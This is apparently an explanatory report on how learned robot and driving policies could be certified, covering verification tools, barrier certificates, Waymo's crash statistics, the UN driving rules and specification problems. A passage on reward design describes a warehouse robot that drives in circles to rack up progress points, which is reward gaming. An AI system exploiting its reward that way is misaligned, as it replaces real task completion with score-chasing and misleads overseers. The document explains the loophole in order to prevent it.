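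### What the tools can handle now

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 of the ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Reluplex had never finished checking the property about strong turns at large vertical separation, but the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample to it in 0.37 seconds.

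The competition's main track had 3,373 questions, and α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them. Its success depended on more than the size of the network:

| What the network does | Parameters | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Sorting small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
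| Classifying larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The largest network was manageable partly because some of the questions posed about it allowed only a few pixels to change. A much smaller network can be harder to verify if the question covers a wide range of inputs.

Robot policies are often much bigger. OpenVLA, an openly released policy from 2024 that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions, has about seven billion parameters, over 500,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Its design also makes verification harder. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, many tools handle only fairly shallow networks with simple neurons, whereas leading policies use transformers (the design behind chatbots) or diffusion models, which produce an action by repeatedly refining random noise. The image-recognising transformers in the competition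 had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN answered only 62% of the questions about them. Learned walking controllers suit the tools better, because many have only a few hundred thousand parameters and take joint angles instead of images.

An assessor would also have to trust the tool. One entrant, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Another, ACT, reported that all 200 properties of the image transformers held, when no other tool could prove more than 123. The organisers accept such a result unless somebody produces a counterexample, and ACT had made ten mistakes elsewhere. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, largely wrote Vibecheck, which came second overall with no recorded errors, over two months. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. An assessor would then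 have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler.

The field of neural network verification is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part. Eleven teams submitted tools the following year.

### From one decision to a whole journey

Even if all ten ACAS Xu properties held, they would not prove that two aircraft never collide. Each property concerns a single advisory, while a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. A *closed-loop* proof covers the network, the machine and its surroundings together.

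One method, *reachability analysis*, calculates every state the machine could be in after each step. Suppose the warehouse robot starts between 1 m and 2 m from an obstacle and updates its speed ten times a second. The two-neuron network gives speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. A crude calculation combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, even though the robot drives slowly when it is close. After four steps, the calculated minimum distance is 0.42 m, which would violate R1, but the robot could actually be no closer than 0.83 m. Better tools keep track of how speed depends on distance, but the errors still build up. The survey found that researchers had mostly demonstrated these methods on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

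Cameras add a further difficulty, since nobody can write R1 as a condition on pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, whose network Ladner and colleagues include in the competition, addresses this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The researchers trained a second network to generate the picture the camera would take from a given position, then joined it to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent everything else that might change in the picture. People can then state requirements in metres and degrees.

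The competition tested one step towards a closed-loop proof for this aircraft. Researchers had replaced the combined network with a set of linear formulas, each with a margin of error, because they make the aircraft's path easier to calculate. The tools had to check whether the network stayed within the margins. Nine tools answered all 60 questions, and the margin was too narrow in one case. A proof built on these formulas also assumes that the aircraft taxis at a steady speed and that the generator can produce every picture the real camera might take. If the generator has never produced a picture of a wet taxiway or a parked truck, the proof doesn't cover them. Someone still has to compare the generated pictures with real ones, which raises the same questions about coverage as EASA's data checks.

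### Safety certificates

Another kind of closed-loop proof avoids calculating the path at all. The developer looks for a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the machine's state, and a constant λ between 0 and 1 that meet three conditions:

- B is zero or less in every starting state;
- B is positive in every unsafe state;
- from any safe state x, the next state x′ satisfies B(x′) ≤ λ · B(x).

If B starts at zero or below, the third condition keeps it there, so the machine never becomes unsafe. The barrier functions in run-time filters use the same idea, but here the developer proves before deployment that the policy satisfies the condition on its own.

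For the two-neuron robot, let B = 0.5 − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, and suppose the robot starts at least 0.5 m away. Between 0.5 m and 2.5 m, each step multiplies B by exactly 0.9. Beyond 2.5 m, the robot moves 0.2 m per step, which also satisfies the condition with λ = 0.9. The robot therefore never comes closer than 0.5 m. This proof assumes that the obstacle stays still, the wheels respond instantly and the sensor is exact. If the sensor overstated every distance by 5 cm, the robot would gradually approach a distance of 0.45 m.

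For more complicated machines, developers often train a second network to act as the certificate. According to the survey, training doesn't guarantee that this network meets the conditions everywhere, so a verification tool has to check it. The competition included 12 such certificates for systems with two to six state variables, and six of them failed. Some were deliberately rough first versions.

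A new obstacle in the robot's way also invalidates a certificate. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose making repairs only in the affected area. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, they first try to adjust the certificate alone. If that fails, they adjust the policy as well, and as a last resort they retrain both. They then check that the robot can safely cross the edge of the box in either direction.

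In tests on four control tasks with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything failed in most cases, and where it worked, the repair was about 17 times faster. The repaired policies earned 16% less reward on average than the originals. The machine would need other protection while waiting for a repair, and the method relies on perception to locate the obstacle.

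Lv and colleagues check the conditions at a finite grid of points, then use a limit on how sharply the functions can change to show that the conditions also hold between those points. Testers of ordinary software have no such limit to rely on. The first stage of the repair is the most promising for certification because it changes the proof but not the policy. The later stages change the policy while it is in service, which EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow.

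### Small changes and sensible behaviour

Many of these proofs arguably establish very little. A common question is whether a tiny change to one picture would alter the network's answer. In one set of 100 competition problems, meant to represent indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The best tools solved 99 of them, but a real robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use. Proving that the network's answer stays the same also doesn't show that the answer was right.

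A deeper objection is that nobody can write "behaves sensibly" as a formula. The survey notes that complete and correct specifications become harder to write as a system becomes harder to model, and robots in unpredictable surroundings are very hard to model. The ACAS Xu property that failed on 35 networks shows that specialists can get even a short specification wrong for a system with few inputs.

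Supporters can reply that proving a partial property still rules out a particular failure, such as reporting "clear of conflict" with an aircraft straight ahead, even if the network has other faults. Useful properties can also concern more than tiny changes in the input. For the network that estimates the life of aircraft parts, Collins Aerospace included questions about whether the estimate moves in the right direction as the readings change. Hand-written requirements are partial too. R1, for example, doesn't cover whether the warehouse robot delivers its load.

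This reply is convincing for the failures on the list. But unlike the old traceability records, a list of proved properties gives no protection against behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, because the network may do anything in situations the list doesn't mention. The gap is fairly small for a policy with five physical inputs, because engineers can divide up the whole range of inputs and write a property for each part, but they can't list all the situations that a household robot working from camera images might meet.

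## Judging the whole machine by its measured record

The main attraction of judging a learned driver by outcomes is that a crash counts whether or not anyone foresaw it, so nobody has to list the hazards in advance, interpret the network or write a formula for sensible driving. Countries already treat human drivers roughly this way. An examiner watches a short sample of driving, and police and insurers deal with what happens afterwards. The drawback is that collecting the evidence exposes the public to the machine, and evidence about the worst outcomes accumulates slowly.

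### How far a car has to drive

In 2016 the research institute RAND worked out how far a driverless car would have to travel to match human drivers, using the same reasoning that gives three billion hours for an airliner's software. RAND started from 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car exactly that dangerous should survive the test no more than one time in twenty:

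e^(−n × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death along the way would raise the requirement to some 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, they would need more than ten billion miles to have a good chance of proving that they were safer. Injury rates can be judged over far fewer miles because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million miles without one would be enough.

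Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a company statement that Waymo was adding more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed RAND's figure in early July.

That doesn't settle the matter, because the miles included deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. RAND's rate also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's comparisons cover city streets without freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately.

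### What the driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo has plenty of data on less severe outcomes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is exact.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
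| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Serious-injury crashes in a single city are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta because no such crash has happened there, but the statement in CleanTechnica put the number expected from a typical driver at only about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as a typical driver would have no such crashes about 30% of the time. The statistically significant results that Waymo (2026) announced for Atlanta in June can therefore only apply to more common outcomes.

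Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which injury claims for its cars were 92% lower than for vehicles in general and 90% lower than for recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

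Independent researchers found a smaller benefit when they included milder crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate. The reduction could be from 59% to 75%, allowing only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for people. But for injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

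Some of the apparent safety comes from empty cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes reported by all American operators and found that nobody was in the vehicle in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes bad enough to involve a tow, an airbag or a significant injury, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars closed about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injuries. This makes it unlikely that empty seats explain most of the reduction in injuries.

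Responsibility is harder to establish. In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo. These accounts come from the operators, though, and their wording can affect which vehicle appears to have hit the other. When Jang had a language model read the narratives, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact indicated that it was.

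Waymo's mistakes tended to involve stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 one of its cars, not yet qualified for freeways, took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. The rule is fair, but it excludes a kind of harm that a very cautious robot may cause more often than a person would.

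Miles driven by a fleet are less independent than miles driven by thousands of people, because every car can share the same fault. Such a fault can stay out of the record for a long time and then affect the whole fleet at once. In April 2026, two months after the Chinese company Apollo Go announced over 118 million driverless miles, its robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. China publishes no crash data for its fleets, and among American operators only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

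### The United Nations rules

Regulators have been unwilling to rely on the record alone, partly because a new car doesn't have one. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has combined several kinds of evidence in a framework, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

The framework has two parts because countries allow cars onto their roads in different ways. A UN Regulation serves countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is meant to also suit countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Both require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk. They also require it to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to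 Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). That is a stricter comparison than Waymo's, which uses the average driver, who is not always competent and careful.

A manufacturer's safety case might claim that its car handles a child running out from between parked cars as well as a careful driver would. A simulator can test this claim in a thousand runs by combining ten values each of the child's speed, the car's speed and the gap between the parked cars. A few dozen runs with a dummy on a test track show whether the simulated braking is realistic, and driving on public roads shows how the car behaves around people who aren't part of a planned test. Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety, including how it decides that a simulator is good enough. Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor it and report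 serious events. This may reveal that children run out in ways the simulator never included.

The rules set few fixed pass marks. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the rules set no single performance figure. As with other safety cases, each authority must decide how much evidence is enough, and here it must also decide what a careful driver would have done. A separate GlobalAutoRegs entry describes a guidance document that should narrow the differences between authorities. It covers the credibility of simulators, the authority's own confirmatory tests and the thresholds for reporting.

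The rules were not yet in force in early December 2026, although many headlines in June described them as adopted. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum voted for them on 24 June, but treaty law requires another step for the UN Regulation. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of draft Regulation No. [185], with the number still in brackets. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected this in January 2027.

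The European Union already had an approval law for fully automated vehicles. The law, published on EUR-Lex, supplements performance tests with evidence from the manufacturer that the system will be free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

### Approval with and without a driver

A car that drives itself under supervision needs a different approval. EUR-Lex's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, and the car must monitor the driver's attention. Approval does not mean that the authority has found the system able to drive alone. Neither this regulation nor the new one requires a particular software design, so an end-to-end policy could in principle qualify under either.

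No federal authority in the United States approves driving software before it is sold. Tesla could therefore sell Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it describes as an end-to-end network, to American drivers on its own responsibility. Federal regulators can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, and some states, including California, require permits for driverless services.

The record of a supervised system is weak evidence of how the policy would perform by itself. Suppose a policy would crash once every 10,000 miles and the driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. The record then shows one crash per million miles, but without the driver the car would crash a hundred times as often. The driver may also become less effective as the policy improves, since IIHS warns that monotony wears down attention and that many drivers trust such systems too much. To learn about the policy itself,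 an assessor would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

There is little public evidence on driverless end-to-end policies. Tesla runs a robotaxi service in Austin and reported two injury crashes there in July 2025, then none from August to mid-March 2026. But Understanding AI notes that Tesla redacts nearly all the important details from its reports, including what happened, and the counts can't be converted to a crash rate without mileage.

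Waymo's much larger record is good evidence that a machine that relies heavily on learning can drive more safely than people do. It is weaker evidence about end-to-end policies, because Waymo's recall filings describe separate functions for predicting what other road users will do and for keeping out of their way, so its cars are not driven by an end-to-end policy in the strict sense.

### Counting trials with robot arms

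General-purpose robot policies have nothing like these records. In one set of tests in 2024, the developers of the robot-arm policy OpenVLA ran it ten times on each of 17 tasks, against about 50 times per task in more thorough studies. With 95% confidence, a perfect score shows the following:

| Trials, all successful | True success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 299 | 99% |
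| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Perfect scores are unusual. A policy that succeeds in seven of ten trials could have a true success rate from 35% to 93%, and one that succeeds in 45 of 50 could have a rate from 78% to 97%. A factory needs a much higher success rate. Even at 99.9%, a robot that packs 500 boxes a day spoils an average of one every two days.

Robot arms have an advantage over cars, because many of their failures do little harm. At two minutes per attempt, 2,995 trials take about 100 hours, and a dozen arms could finish them in a day if someone kept resetting the boxes. A company could plausibly measure how often its robot drops things. But a success rate counts harmless and dangerous failures alike, so a policy that fails 1% of the time might be missing the box or hitting a worker. Injuries would have to be counted separately, and measuring their rate is as slow for robot arms as for cars.

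### When version 2 replaces version 1

The software behind all these records keeps changing. Waymo pools its miles across releases because, it explains, splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge whether the service as a whole has made the streets safer, but the latest release, which passengers actually ride in, may be safer or less safe than the pooled record.

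Waymo's school bus recall shows how a software update can make earlier safety evidence unreliable. Its cars had long included a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing with the federal road-safety regulator, some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were flashing. The feature itself had not changed, but its good record had depended on predictions that no longer worked the same way.

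Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault did not show up in the crash figures. It updated all 3,067 vehicles in November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

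Aviation's draft standard allows only fixed models, which do not learn in service. Road rules allow for frequent updates and regulate how manufacturers make them. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs an audited process for software updates and must judge before each release whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. In the United States, Waymo tests each candidate release against its own criteria and decides for itself whether to deploy it.

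How much of the old evidence still applies after an update depends partly on how much the update changes. Suppose versions 1 and 2 drive the same 10,000 simulated trips, and both give exactly the same commands on 9,900 of them. Those trips must end the same way, so version 2's failure rate can be at most one percentage point higher. A developer who edits one hand-written rule can often use this argument. Retraining changes most of a network's parameters, so the commands differ slightly on nearly every trip and the limit becomes too loose to be useful.

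A Bayesian calculation can give the old evidence partial credit. Suppose version 1 of the warehouse robot's policy ran for three million hours without a serious failure, and version 2 has so far run for 300,000. If each old hour counts as a fraction w of a new one, and the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the 95% upper limit on version 2's rate is:

ln(20) / (300,000 + w × 3,000,000)

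The limit is 0.9 failures per million hours with full credit for the earlier version's record, 5 with a tenth of the credit, and 10 with none. The formula doesn't determine w, the weight given to that record, which has to come from an argument about how similar the two versions are. Insurers have a related problem when a fleet moves into new conditions, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) proposes a way to weight the earlier miles.

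An assessor could instead ask how likely it is that the update introduced a new fault. Call that probability p, and suppose the fault would cause r failures per hour. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the fault exists falls to:

p·e^(−rt) / (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and the fault would occur once in 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours without it reduce the probability to about half a percent. A hundred robots could log those hours in under two weeks, which is a good reason to release an update to part of a fleet first. If the fault would occur only once in a million hours, the same trial only reduces the probability to 9.7%.

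Regression tests, which repeat old scenarios on the new version, have a similar limit. If an update causes no new failure in 10,000 scenarios chosen at random from real operation, it has probably broken fewer than 0.03% of such situations. Developers can also add rare situations on purpose, but a test would have caught the school-bus fault only if the bus stayed still long enough for the car to treat itself as an obstruction.

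Sometimes a developer can change where a machine operates without changing how it drives. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo's cars might slow for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but not stop. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). The cars' record on dry roads still applied to those that continued to drive there.

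## Whether a policy's behaviour can be specified and kept separate

Waymo could respond to flooded roads because it could write down what its cars must avoid and restrict them without changing how they drive. The six approaches to certifying learned policies differ mainly in how often they assume a developer can do both.

### The argument that some functions have no specification

In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued that some functions of a modern car are impossible to specify completely. They worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD and the parts maker Bosch. One of their examples was an emergency brake that uses radar. Its simple safety goal is that the brake must not fire unless a collision is unavoidable.

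To turn that goal into software, an engineer must relate "vehicle" and "unavoidable" to things the radar can measure. For older systems such as stability control, physics supplies the relation. But vehicles can reflect radar in endless ways, and the engineer has only a set of recorded samples. A training algorithm, or a programmer adjusting thresholds by experiment, generalises from them. The finished software handles the samples correctly, but no document defines the correct answer for any other reflection. Reviewers can confirm that the programmers implemented the algorithm correctly without knowing whether the software will classify a drink can or a drain cover as a car.

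Spanfelner and colleagues thought that better sensors would never remove this weakness. "Unavoidable" is just as hard to define, because it depends on predicting what people will do. Physics alone can establish that a collision is unavoidable only a few hundred milliseconds beforehand. Braking at 8 m/s² for 0.3 s slows a car travelling at 50 km/h by only about 9 km/h. Braking earlier requires assumptions about how other drivers will behave, and these will sometimes be wrong.

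Salay and colleagues restated the argument in 2017, using the example of pedestrians. They cited psychological research suggesting that everyday categories like "pedestrian" need examples as well as rules to define them, and concluded that recognising a pedestrian might be "inherently unspecifiable". A year later, Salay and Czarnecki softened this to "may not be completely specifiable".

The softer version is easier to defend, because ordinary software also relies on imperfect descriptions of the world. Spanfelner and colleagues mention a German court case about an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as a certain acceleration. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened. The software had met a specification that was wrong. But an engineer can study an acceleration threshold before building anything, whereas a network's learned rule exists only after training.

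### How far a partial specification goes

A developer can specify a good deal about pedestrians without defining what a pedestrian is. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes a specification that lists the facts a detector must report, such as a person's position, movement and activity, and the conditions that affect detection, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden. The specification would also set a detection range and limits on error and delay for each driving situation.

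*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a requirement that the system detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of no more than 1 m along the road. This requirement is testable, but no current perception system can meet it with certainty. Even a perfect definition of a pedestrian would not produce a perfect detector. In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), two people described clients whose requirements were clear and precise but impossible to meet.

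*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction, recognises both incomplete requirements and technical limitations as sources of danger. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), however, the standard offers general guidelines for finding technical limitations but refers to no method for dealing with gaps in the requirements.

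Spanfelner and colleagues proposed accepting the gap. A developer would identify the factors that cause sensor errors, test combinations of them, estimate how often the system would violate its safety goal, and compare the result with an accepted rate. The aviation committee later similarly defined safety in terms of thresholds and accepted error.

A policy's required behaviour can be easier to specify than a detector's. Requirement R1, for instance, is stated in metres. Only the word "obstacle" refers to a category, and using a laser scanner avoids most of the difficulty of specifying that category.

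### Traffic rules as formulas

The best-known attempt to specify good driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out RSS as five rules that interpret the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car must not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where it can't see well, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

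The rule about the vehicle ahead becomes a minimum distance:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. During that time the car behind may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it must allow for in the car in front. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s² and b is 4 m/s². The distance then depends on B:

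| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| Stops instantly | 65 m |

If every car kept 65 m back, traffic would hardly flow, but a car whose following distance only allows for the car ahead braking at 6 m/s² may hit it if it brakes at 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values, because the values determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another. Somebody still has to decide how careful a driver should be, but a formula makes that decision visible.

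In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) points out that RSS is more a way of breaking safety down into conditions that people can check than a method of driving. It therefore applies to a learned policy as well as to hand-written code. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-assisted proof that cars obeying the rules do not collide along their direction of travel.

RSS is strong evidence that driving decisions can be specified, but it covers only some of what a self-driving car must do. Its formula uses the distance to the car in front, so it depends on perception to detect that car. Its rules are for avoiding collisions, so they don't cover what a robotaxi should do after one. A vehicle can also break a clear rule, as in Waymo's school-bus fault.

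### What a human licence takes for granted

If nobody has written the requirements as formulas, a developer could start from human licensing, as Fisher and colleagues propose. The developer would examine the licence tests, the abilities that examiners assume without testing, the laws and the good reasons for breaking them, and the controls designed for human hands and minds.

Scenario tests would have to replace written exams, because software could store all the rules without being able to apply them. Other tests could be dropped, since nobody needs to check whether an autopilot is aggressive, and one that works only at cruising altitude does not have to show that it can land.

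The untested abilities are harder to list. Pilots don't want to crash, and they know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. They can also make sense of confusing instruments. On one flight, an exploding engine set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to state how much work a system must do. An automated air traffic controller could prevent every conflict by grounding all the aircraft. Similarly, a warehouse robot that never moves meets R1, so its specification also needs a minimum number of deliveries.

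This approach helps in deciding what to require of a robot, but not in deciding what score should count as a pass. A short driving test works because the examiner can assume that a person who stops for one cyclist will stop for the next, an assumption no one can make about a trained network.

### Why a reward is not a specification

Developers who use reinforcement learning write a reward function, which scores every behaviour rather than separating acceptable from unacceptable behaviour as a requirement does. Training can therefore accept worse behaviour in one respect in exchange for better behaviour in another.

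*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a common loophole in which a robot goes round in circles to collect points for progress. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a point for every metre it moves towards a shelf 20 m away, loses nothing for moving back, and earns 10 points for arriving. A direct delivery earns 30 points. Driving round a circle 2 m across earns about 2 points a lap, so 16 laps earn more than a delivery. The developer can close this loophole by deducting a point for every metre in the wrong direction, as the reward for York's simulated delivery vehicle did in effect. Knox and colleagues think that calling such behaviour gaming or hacking, as people often do, unfairly blames the software, since training produced exactly the behaviour that was rewarded.

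Nine of the reward functions examined from published research on self-driving cars allowed a comparison between a car that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score.

The size of the crash penalty determines how much risk the reward tolerates. If staying parked scores 0, a successful trip 100 and a crash −50, then driving scores better on average whenever the chance of success p satisfies:

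100p − 50(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > 1/3.

The reward therefore favours a car that crashes on more than half its trips. The penalty would have to be about 100 million points to rule out anything worse than one crash in a million trips. Knox and colleagues estimated that none of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk American teenager's, although one was for a racing video game.

A developer can't simply choose the larger penalty, because a policy crashes often early in training and may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. A reward thus has to help the policy learn as well as describe what people want, and values that help it learn can make that description inaccurate.

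Some training methods track penalties for unsafe behaviour separately from the reward and set a limit on them. But as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* explains, the limit applies to the expected total. A policy can meet it and still have a few terrible runs.

### The 2017 advice against end-to-end learning

Even a clear requirement is hard to use if no identifiable part of the system is responsible for meeting it. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. In their conclusion they went further, saying the standard should allow machine learning only inside individual components.

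The standard assumes that a system consists of parts that people can understand and check separately. In a conventional self-driving car, one component finds the lane and another plans a path. Researchers might discover that some region of an end-to-end network detects lanes, but retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it completely. Evidence gathered about the lane detector before retraining would then no longer apply. Salay and colleagues added that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more data.

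### What developers build now

Many recent policies for robot arms do not follow this advice. Like OpenVLA, they are *vision-language-action* models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into a movement. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a vision-language model processes the images and instruction, and an "action head" converts the result into seven numbers. Six specify how the gripper should move and turn, and the seventh specifies how far it should open. Some action heads are diffusion models, and others produce a series of codes one at a time, much as a chatbot produces words.

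The training reward there was 1 if the arm finished the task in time and 0 if it didn't, so a robot couldn't earn it by doing something else, such as driving in circles. But unless the definition of success covers damage, an arm that breaks a glass while finishing the task gets the same reward as one that breaks nothing.

*ActionGround* (2026) points out that these models have no built-in check on whether a movement suits the arm's current position and speed, and don't distinguish between grasping an object and putting it down. As a result, the gripper may close beside an object instead of around it, or overshoot when placing something precisely. *ActionGround* leaves the trained model unchanged and corrects its commands while the robot is running. Even without checks inside the model, a factory arm would still have its speed limits and protective stops.

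Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise. The company can train the whole system together, from sensors to driving, so a driving error can also lead to changes in perception. But the model must still produce an explicit description of objects and the road, which other software can check. A separate layer on the car then examines each planned path.

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* rejected pure end-to-end driving because people can't easily understand how such a system makes decisions. But Waymo had also replaced many small modules with a few large models because it found the small modules impossible to maintain. It has therefore given up much of the component structure that Salay and colleagues wanted to protect, while keeping a boundary around the planned path.

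It is unclear how solid that boundary is. The checking layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but it is also based on AI and uses reinforcement learning. The model that plans the path also produces signals for validating it. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, the checking layer might overlook the same person unless it detects people independently. Waymo does not explain in either post whether it does. The usual argument for a checking layer is that engineers can verify it more easily than the system it checks, but that may not be true here.

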